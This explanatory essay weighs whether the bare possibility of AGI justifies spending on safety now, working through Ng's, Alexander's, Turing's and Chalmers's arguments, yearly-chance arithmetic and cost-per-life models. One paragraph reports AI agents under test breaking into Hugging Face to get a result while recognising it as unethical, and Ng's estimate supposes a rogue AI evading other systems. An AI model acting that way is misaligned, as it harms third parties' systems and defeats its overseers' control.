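# Is the Possibility of AGI Enough to Justify Safety Work Now?

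## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Several large technology companies are trying to build it. Some people who think these companies may succeed want safety work to begin now, before anyone knows what the finished system will look like. Others think this work can wait, and may have to.

The argument for starting now goes like this:

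1. AGI is possible.
2. Because it is possible, it will probably come sooner or later.
3. When it comes, it could cause a catastrophe.
4. So safety work should start now.

The argument for waiting starts from the fact that nobody knows how capable large language models (LLMs) can become. Most leading AI systems are LLMs, which developers train to predict text.

1. Present methods may lead nowhere.
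2. AGI would then be far off.
3. A risk that far off belongs to people not yet born, or not yet working.
4. So people today can leave safety work to them.

Both arguments skip a step before the conclusion. In the argument for starting now, the first three lines have no dates, but the fourth is about today. In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to close that gap with two extra premises, which the forum thread *SSC Discussion* reproduces. They are that useful research is already possible and that waiting until the need is obvious would be unwise. Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of his premises about the future, which were that human-level AI will come if humanity survives, that far more capable AI will follow, and that human existence will then depend on that AI's goals. He was about 50% confident in the two premises about acting now.

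If present methods may lead nowhere, it follows only that AGI may be far off. The argument for waiting needs to show either that AGI is far off or that the chance of an early arrival can be disregarded. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) gives a recent version of the argument's opening premises. Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person or group of people) and that it may not be possible. If it is possible, he writes, it will require many key innovations, and scaling up LLMs will not be nearly enough. But superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, and Newport does not conclude that the matter should be left to later generations.

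### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI vary, and some computer scientists avoid the term as undefined and unmeasurable, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. That month, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, proposed a more scientific way to define and assess it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argues for waiting, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His definition is stricter than one that requires nearly all such tasks. A system could do almost all human intellectual work for years before it mastered the last few tasks, so a forecast based on Ng's definition should be later than one based on the looser definition, even if both forecasters expect the same course of events.

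Safety work means research, policy and preparation intended to prevent catastrophe from AGI. It excludes most of what governments already do about AI, such as setting rules for medical devices or for software that decides who gets a loan. People who oppose early safety work often support those rules.

An outcome is possible if neither logic nor physics rules it out, plausible if there is some positive reason to expect it, and probable if it is more likely than not. Public statements about human extinction from AI cover much of this range. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, denies even the possibility. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports him as saying there is "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, asserts only the possibility. "It's not zero," she told Fortune (2026) in August, adding that anything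 beyond that would be a guess, but that it would still be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20% within three decades, which makes extinction plausible but not probable.

These figures concern extinction. The arrival of AGI has its own odds, and a person can think AGI is probable but a disaster from it barely possible. In the argument for starting now, line 1 uses "possible", the weakest of the three words, and line 2 uses "probable", the strongest. Line 3 uses "could", which a reader may take to mean either possible or plausible, and the case for spending money on safety is very different under each reading.

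### Whether, when, and what to do

People often conflate three questions: whether AGI will come, when it will come, and what anyone should do about it today. An answer to one does not settle the others.

Even if AGI is possible, what to do now depends on when it will arrive and what else will arrive first. A commenter in *SSC Discussion* pointed out that someone might accept Alexander's opening premise, that AGI will come if humanity lasts long enough, but also put 99% on humanity destroying itself first and less than 1% on strong AI before the year 3000. That person would have little reason to worry about AI now. In the talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a safety researcher similarly concedes that nobody should be working on AI safety if AI is 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) is 20 years away.

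In November 2026, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how soon an intelligence explosion might yield AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the probability of this happening before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%, but both held that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

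There is also a position between acting now and ignoring the issue. According to a commenter in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks that human-level AI is not near, that important issues will arise when it is, and that for now people should talk about them but not act.

### Turing's talk of 1951

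In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued from what he called universality, the principle that a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can reproduce the output of any machine whose behaviour can be calculated. If the brain is such a machine, a computer can imitate it.

Turing acknowledged the assumptions behind his argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. The computers of the day probably lacked the storage, and Turing thought the job would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer. Nobody knew how to write the program either. The argument from universality therefore establishes only that such a program is possible, and only if the assumptions hold. Turing was also "inclined to believe"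 that someone would find the program, but he offered this as opinion. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a person.

Late in the talk, Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he expected that the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this danger with the chance that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. That is also a theoretical possibility, and "hardly controversial", but people have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without their growing much cleverer that they no longer worry about it. They feel that it won't happen for several million years, if ever. Turing thought the machine danger was much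 closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause of anxiety.

Turing's comparison with pigs shows that he did not treat bare possibility as a reason for concern. Pigs and machines could both surpass humans, but he set aside the danger from pigs because it was too far off. His thousand years is the latest likely date for machines to surpass humans, if they ever do, and it could happen sooner. He said almost nothing about what to do and proposed no precautions. He ended the talk by saying he believed that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

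### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known case for postponing safety work comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford, helped start the Google Brain research team and in 2015 was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that February, preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing issue hundreds of years from now, after the planet is colonised, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

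Ng's comparison combines two claims, that dangerous AI is far off and that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on it. He derives the second from the first, but either can be true alone. Researchers may not know how to start on a problem that is close, and they may be able to answer questions today about one that is a century away.

The two claims also need different evidence. Ng based his claim about distance on machine translation. Translation systems had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". This is a reasonable inference about the methods of 2015, but it doesn't indicate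 how long the new ideas would take to find. For the claim about useful work, Ng gave only the analogy in the interview. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* noticed the difference at the time, observing that the usual arguments over whether AI is imminent and what goals it would have did not address Ng's short objection that he saw no fruitful open problem. Testing that objection requires examining proposed research problems one by one.

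Ng repeated the line in a milder form at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. He granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about and did not object to a committee studying the matter, but said "I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). His choice about his own time is compatible with other people starting at once. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng went further and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom". He also wrote there that everyone in the field hopes for a breakthrough and none of them can predict when one will come. If AGI depends on a breakthrough, that uncertainty weakens confident forecasts that it is centuries away as much as confident forecasts that it is near.

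*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a longer version of Ng's line, in which he adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". This implies that preparing for AGI will take less time than developing it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply to Ng addresses that claim.

### What Ng has said since

Ng still thinks AGI is a long way off, but his estimate has shortened. "I see no reason why we won't get there someday," he told TIME in 2023, but he said someday felt "quite far" and that scaling up transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, would not be enough alone. By early 2026 he was saying AGI was decades away, according to Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). He said the same in September, according to a Chinese account of a later interview, 虎嗅网's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026). The comparison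 with 2015 is loose, because the figure of hundreds or thousands of years was for AI turning evil, not for AGI. Still, AGI in decades would arrive within the careers of people now entering the field, so line 3 of the argument for waiting, which leaves the risk to people not yet born or not yet working, does not follow on Ng's current estimate.

His reasons have changed as well. In December 2023 he submitted the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which says that most arguments for extinction from AI "boil down to 'it could happen'", and that he can no more disprove them than he can prove that radio waves from Earth will not bring hostile aliens. To get past bare possibility he proposed listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. His illustration covers the next 100 years:

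- a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
- other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the figures gives 1 in 10,000,000 per century, or about one expected extinction every billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that can escape its makers' control may also be good at hiding from other systems. If so, the second figure should be higher than it would be for AI in general.

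The first figure rests partly on the claim that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, has since reported a case that weakens this support. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that the agents recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical but went ahead anyway to get a test result. This is far less serious than causing human extinction, but it shows that agents can know what people want and still act against it.

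In his Senate statement, Ng also gave up much of the claim that there is nothing useful to do. He asked the government to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out realistic catastrophe scenarios, including AI takeover, and estimate how likely they are. Such research is a modest form of safety work.

In September 2026, Ng dismissed warnings of existential risk on Bloomberg TV as "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused the AI industry of playing up catastrophe to win attention and influence its own regulation. A bad motive would be a reason to check the warnings more carefully, but it has no bearing on when AGI arrives. European lawmakers have put loss of control in the same recital of the EU's AI Act as cyberattacks and industrial accidents,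 which Ng would rather they worried about. In the letter that opens the October issue of his newsletter, Ng accepts that AI's power leaves the field with "real problems to solve". He proposes to deal with runaway agents through better software engineering and safety practices, especially for models still in testing, rather than a pause in development.

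## From "AGI is possible" to "AGI will come eventually"

Many people on both sides of the dispute, Ng among them, accept that AGI will come one day. People who want safety work now often go further and say that the only question is when. That is line 2 of their argument, and it does not follow from line 1, because plenty of possible things never happen. To get from line 1 to line 2, they usually point out that brains show matter can think, computers keep improving, and people badly want better ones.

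### Brains, progress and incentives

Alexander's first premise is that human-level AI will come if humanity survives. He explained on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that he was so confident of this because it assumes only that a trend that keeps moving towards something will eventually reach it. Most of his commenters did not dispute this, but doubted that there was any point in worrying yet.

In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argued that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming must reject one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in a physical system. The brain supports this, since it is made of atoms and thinks flexibly about many subjects. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because they want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer, understand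 economies and improve climate science. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence, which matters for superintelligence but not for AGI. Harris could imagine progress stopping for good only if something destroyed civilisation, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid.

Harris makes the second assumption conditional, saying people will improve the technology "if we are at all able to". Strong incentives bring money and talent to a problem, but they don't guarantee a solution. People have long wanted a cure for the common cold, for example, and still don't have one.

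Harris also thinks slow progress would only delay the outcome, since "any progress is enough" to reach it eventually. This is false if gains shrink fast enough. Suppose AI improves by 10 points on some scale in one decade, 5 in the next, 2.5 in the one after, and so on. It improves for ever but never gains more than 20 points in total. If human level is 25 points away, AI never reaches it, even if civilisation survives.

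The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated this step more carefully in *The Singularity*. His premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than AGI, and "before long" means within centuries.

One of Chalmers's two arguments for this premise concerns brain emulation:

1. The brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws.
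2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. An emulation of this kind would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

This route would let people copy intelligence without understanding it. It also avoids several older objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since nothing in the argument requires an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle argues that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acts with superhuman intelligence will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. The objection Chalmers takes most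 seriously is that something non-physical helps to run the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

Line 2 of the emulation argument is the weakest because it predicts what people will be able to do. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, which is again a claim about what is possible. His only other support is that biologists keep learning more about living machines and that this progress seems to have no limits, which is the same trend Alexander uses.

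Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But as Chalmers acknowledges, evolution may have needed enormous luck. Its success on Earth is weak evidence against this, because people can ask how lucky evolution was only on a planet where it produced intelligence.

Some biology that Alexander cites for another purpose slightly supports this step. Human brains evolved from ape brains in a couple of million years, which he considers too short a time to redesign the mind. Dolphins, which he rates as almost as intelligent as humans, split from the human line tens of millions of years ago. Either intelligence evolved twice, or the common ancestor, probably no cleverer than a rat, already had most of what intelligence requires. Either way, getting from a rat's brain to a human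 one looks fairly easy for evolution, though getting from no brain to a rat's may have taken extraordinary luck.

Chalmers also concedes that every path to AI had by then proved surprisingly difficult. Pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed, and he thinks these failures should significantly change people's expectations. He still put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

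### What could stop it

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances. A nuclear war or an accident with nanotechnology could end technological progress, or energy and money could run short. Others involve motivation. People may stop wanting to build AI as it gets closer, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle.

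Harris lists only catastrophes as things that could stop progress. But progress would also stop if the world decided against AGI and enforced the decision, and people might be content with that. Harris would presumably answer that intelligence is too valuable for anyone to give up. Chalmers heard a related answer from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not block AI because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone, but a weaker objection to an agreement among all the countries able to build AGI. Chalmers, however, doubts that prevention would work indefinitely.

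The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, criticized it in a piece for the technology think tank IEET. He complained that Chalmers attached "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion, so that each held unless something got in the way, and that he would not define AI. The published paper does define AI. Chalmers also agrees that the conclusion would be almost trivial if anything that stopped AI from arriving counted as a defeater, and the paper excludes that reading. If engineers try for centuries and can't build AI, that counts against the premise. Chalmers admits that some cases are less clear, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity.

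Even with a clear boundary, Chalmers's conclusion is conditional on nothing stopping people before they build AGI. To conclude that "AGI will come eventually", one also needs the probability that this condition holds for however many years the work takes.

### Adding up the yearly chances

Let h(t) be the yearly chance in year t, which is the probability that AGI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. AGI is still missing at the end of year T only if it failed to arrive in every year up to then, so:

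P(arrival by year T) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The years do not have to be independent, because each h(t) is already the chance given that all the earlier years passed without AGI.

When the yearly chances are small, the product on the right is close to e^(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly chances so far. If S grows without limit, the product falls to zero and the probability of arrival tends to 1. If S levels off and arrival is not certain in any single year, the product levels off above zero, and some probability of "never" remains. The yearly chances therefore have to add up without limit, which AGI staying possible every year does not guarantee.

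| Yearly chance of AGI | Arrival within 100 years | Within 300 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 2% a year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 1%, constant, against a 0.2% yearly chance of collapse or a lasting ban | 58% | 81% | 83% |

People who say "when, not whether" usually have the first row in mind. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it still hasn't arrived falls to 0.37 after 100 years (0.99^100) and 0.05 after 300.

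In the second row, the yearly chance falls from 1% to 0.98%, then to 0.96%, and so on. These chances add up to only 0.5 over infinitely many years, so the probability that AGI never arrives is about e^(−0.5), or 61%. The probability that it ever arrives is therefore only about 39%, even though it could arrive in any year. The yearly chance might shrink like this if researchers try their most promising ideas first, or if investors lose patience.

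In the third row, the 1% applies only while people are still able and free to build AGI. Each year AGI may arrive (1%), a collapse or ban may end the attempt (0.2%), or neither may happen. The probability that AGI comes first is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 83%. If the chance of a collapse or ban doubles to 0.4% a year, that probability drops to 71%. The imagined forecaster in *SSC Discussion* who put 99% on humanity destroying itself first must think self-destruction is 99 times as likely as AGI in a typical year. These calculations assume that the collapse or ban is lasting. If people could recover from the collapse or repeal the ban, work would resume, and AGI's long-run probability would be higher than 83%.

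We could also be certain that AGI will come eventually and still know very little about when. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI arriving is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so AGI is bound to arrive if nothing stops the work. But it would take roughly 10^30 years for the chance that it has arrived to reach 50%.

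### Whether AGI is possible at all

All these sums take line 1 for granted. Some researchers dispute it, or accept it only in a sense too weak to help.

In 2016 AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University, reported that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Stuart Russell quoted the line in a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He said the report offered no arguments or evidence for it, and asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compared the AI100 researchers to cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there will never be a cure.

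Russell's question rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says "impossible". But he reads the AI100 sentence as denying that even human-level AI is possible, when it mentions only superhuman robots. A suitable arrangement of atoms may also exist without anyone ever finding it. His warning against "betting against human ingenuity" is sensible advice about precautions, but it does not show that ingenuity will succeed.

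*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that a computer could reproduce human thought in principle, but denies that anyone can build such a system in practice by machine learning. It quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. It then offers a proof that the task is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that nobody could ever supply them.

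The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a human might slightly more often than chance would. The method doesn't even have to work every time. The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples from some source of data and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
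2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has proved this puzzle intractable.
3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's data and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. If not, the second would.
4. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

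The proof relies on the standard but unproved assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the proof that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at step 3. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's data can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its output with a cryptographic function. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. Human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players, for example, make legal moves), which a learning method with suitable built-in assumptions can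 exploit.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks computers can already learn. If one replaces human behaviour with labelled photographs, the proof implies that no computer can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, yet researchers had trained a neural network to do this by 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, cites Guerzhoy and also treats the proof as flawed.

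Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from records of behaviour. Chalmers's emulation would start from the brain's structure, information that Dr Ingenia never receives.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. As strict materialists, they accept that the brain is a physical system, but they think nobody can obtain an adequate model of it. An exact simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings.

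They also don't think that machine learning gets around this, because it relies on new data resembling the training data, while people live among non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens along a single path. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but almost every individual player loses about 5% a round in the long run.

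The particle count is a strong objection to a perfect copy of a brain, but Chalmers needs only a copy that behaves approximately like the original, and nobody knows how much physical detail that takes. The argument from non-ergodic processes has a different weakness. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain handles such processes without preparation, so at least one physical system can do it, and evolution produced that system without a mathematical model. They deny that computer optimisation could achieve something similar. But their formal argument shows only that good results in training do not guarantee good results in new conditions, and a method without a guarantee may still work. They also concede that the flaws they find in AI benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

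In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi granted that true AI is logically possible but called it utterly implausible, because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He argued that when people say AI "could" end humanity, they often mean only that the idea contains no contradiction. In the same sense, a relative you have never heard of could have left you a fortune, but you would be foolish to start spending it.

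Floridi is right that being logically possible does not make AGI likely. Turing treated the possibility that pigs might supersede us in much the same way. But the case for AGI has always rested on more than logical possibility. Evolution produced brains without foresight, which is a positive reason to think that other general intelligences can exist too. It is a weaker reason to think that people can build one. The best evidence for that is how close engineers have come, and Floridi's claim that they did not know where to begin was a judgement about the state of engineering in 2016.

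### Leaving room for "never"

Saying that AGI is a matter of "when, not whether" assumes more than that a working design is possible. It also assumes that people can find one with the resources available to them, that they will keep looking, that their chance of success each year won't shrink too fast, and that nothing will permanently stop them first. Each of these assumptions is reasonable but uncertain, and a forecaster can assign probabilities to them.

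Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that people can never build AGI, and otherwise expects a constant 1% chance each year that it arrives. The forecaster's probability of arrival is then 57% within 100 years and never rises above 90%. Including the 0.2% yearly threat of collapse or a lasting ban lowers that maximum to 75%.

The forecaster should also follow Chalmers's advice to learn from failed predictions. If 100 years pass without AGI, the probability that people can never build it rises from 10% to about 23%, and after 300 years to about 69%. The estimated chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls from 0.9% at the start to about 0.77% after 100 years and 0.31% after 300.

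The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 75% chance that humans will produce at least human-level AI within about 300 years if no major disaster intervenes. The other 25% covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all. If the yearly chance stayed constant at about 0.46%, the cumulative probability would reach 75% after 300 years and keep rising towards 100%. If the yearly chance shrank over time, the cumulative probability could instead level off at 75%. Two people could therefore agree on the odds for each of the next 300 years and still disagree about whether AGI is inevitable, but that disagreement would give them almost no reason to act differently today.

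## How likely AGI must be to justify spending on safety now

Spending on AGI safety is justified only if AGI might cause a catastrophe, safety work would make that catastrophe less likely, and no other use of the money would do more good. Even certainty that AGI will arrive would not show that these conditions hold, so the possibility of AGI is not enough by itself to justify the spending.

A common way to weigh probability and stakes together is expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. Charity B will probably save nobody, but its expected value is 10 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value chooses it. Safety work is like Charity B, but far more lives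 are at stake and the chance of success is unknown.

### Counting only people now alive

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the period a government is planning for, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. Leave out future generations and count only the 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is:

8 billion × 0.10 × 0.05 = 40 million

Now suppose a $10 billion safety programme would remove 1% of this risk. It would save 400,000 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each.

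Governments make similar calculations for road barriers and air-quality rules, using the "value of a statistical life". This is the most they will pay for many small reductions in risk that together are expected to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, lowering each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth up to $142 per person. The safety programme costs less than a five-hundredth of the $14.2 million for each death it is expected to prevent.

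If AGI is less likely, the cost per life rises in proportion:

| Chance of AGI | Expected deaths | Lives the programme saves | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 million | 400,000 | $25,000 |
| 1% | 4 million | 40,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 4,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.01% | 40,000 | 400 | $25 million |

AGI is possible in every row, but in the last row the programme costs almost twice what the department would pay. The break-even chance of AGI is very low, about 1 in 5,700, which helps explain why people who want safety work now are often untroubled by doubts about whether AGI is near.

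However, the threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. A US government that counted only its own roughly 340 million people would save 17,000 lives in expectation, at about $590,000 each. It would break even at a 1 in 240 chance of AGI. A philanthropist might set a stricter test than any government. If another charity could save a life for $5,000, the programme would be a poor use of the philanthropist's money even with a 10% chance of AGI, unless it removed 5% of the risk instead of 1%. The comparison also depends on lead time, because the same $10 billion might buy more safety if spent later.

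The 1% is the hardest figure to defend. The 5% can at least be compared with surveys of AI researchers, but nobody has observed how much extinction risk $10 billion removes. Safety work could also backfire, for example by making a dangerous system look trustworthy enough to release. If the programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 3% and a 40% chance of raising it by 2%, it still cuts the risk by 1% on average. If the chances are 50% each, the average cut is only 0.5%, and the cost per life saved doubles.

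### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income should go to reducing the risk. He starts with the example of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit. He grants that nobody knows whether this was the right amount, but he thinks the risk from AI over the next decade may be at least as large as the risk from Covid-19.

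In his model, a typical person splits income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of several years, humanity faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. Spending on safety should rise until the last dollar brings as much benefit as it would if spent on consumption.

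Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- a 1% risk of extinction over ten years if nobody spends anything on safety;
- half of that risk is beyond the reach of any spending;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year;
- future generations count for nothing.

The 1% combines the chance of AGI with the chance that it kills everyone. In the worked example, 10% and 5% multiply to 0.5%, a figure Jones also considers.

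| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can reach only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the reachable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Because most of these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion a year for the US) in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. Jones told Stanford's business school that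 he can't give the exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

These shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version of the model. In the baseline case, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or roughly $134,000 each if GDP is about $85,000 a person. This spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's spending from people's consumption. If it subtracted all ten, the best level of baseline spending would be zero, since even a full year's GDP would buy a reduction worth only $25,000 a person.

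Jones's simpler point still holds. If a life is worth $10 million, people should be willing to pay up to $100,000 each to escape a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Whether they should spend anything depends on how much safety the money buys. On Jones's baseline assumptions, removing the first 1% of the risk would cost about 3% of a year's GDP, or some $900 billion for the United States. In the worked example, the same reduction costs $10 billion, or about $29 per American. With a 0.5% risk of extinction, that reduction would be worth $500 to each of them.

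Two people could therefore agree on the odds of AGI and of catastrophe but disagree about the budget because only one of them thinks safety research works. Ng's 2015 remark that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem was about whether such research works. The first $10 billion may well achieve more than Jones's formula implies, since researchers can begin with the most promising projects, but this hasn't been measured.

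### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning can also lead to absurd advice. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some critics think the case for safety work has the same flaw, because it relies on an immense stake to make up for a negligible probability.

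The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Monton calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Bernoulli was trying to solve the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite expected payout but nobody would pay much to play it. Monton argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected value will needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and near death.

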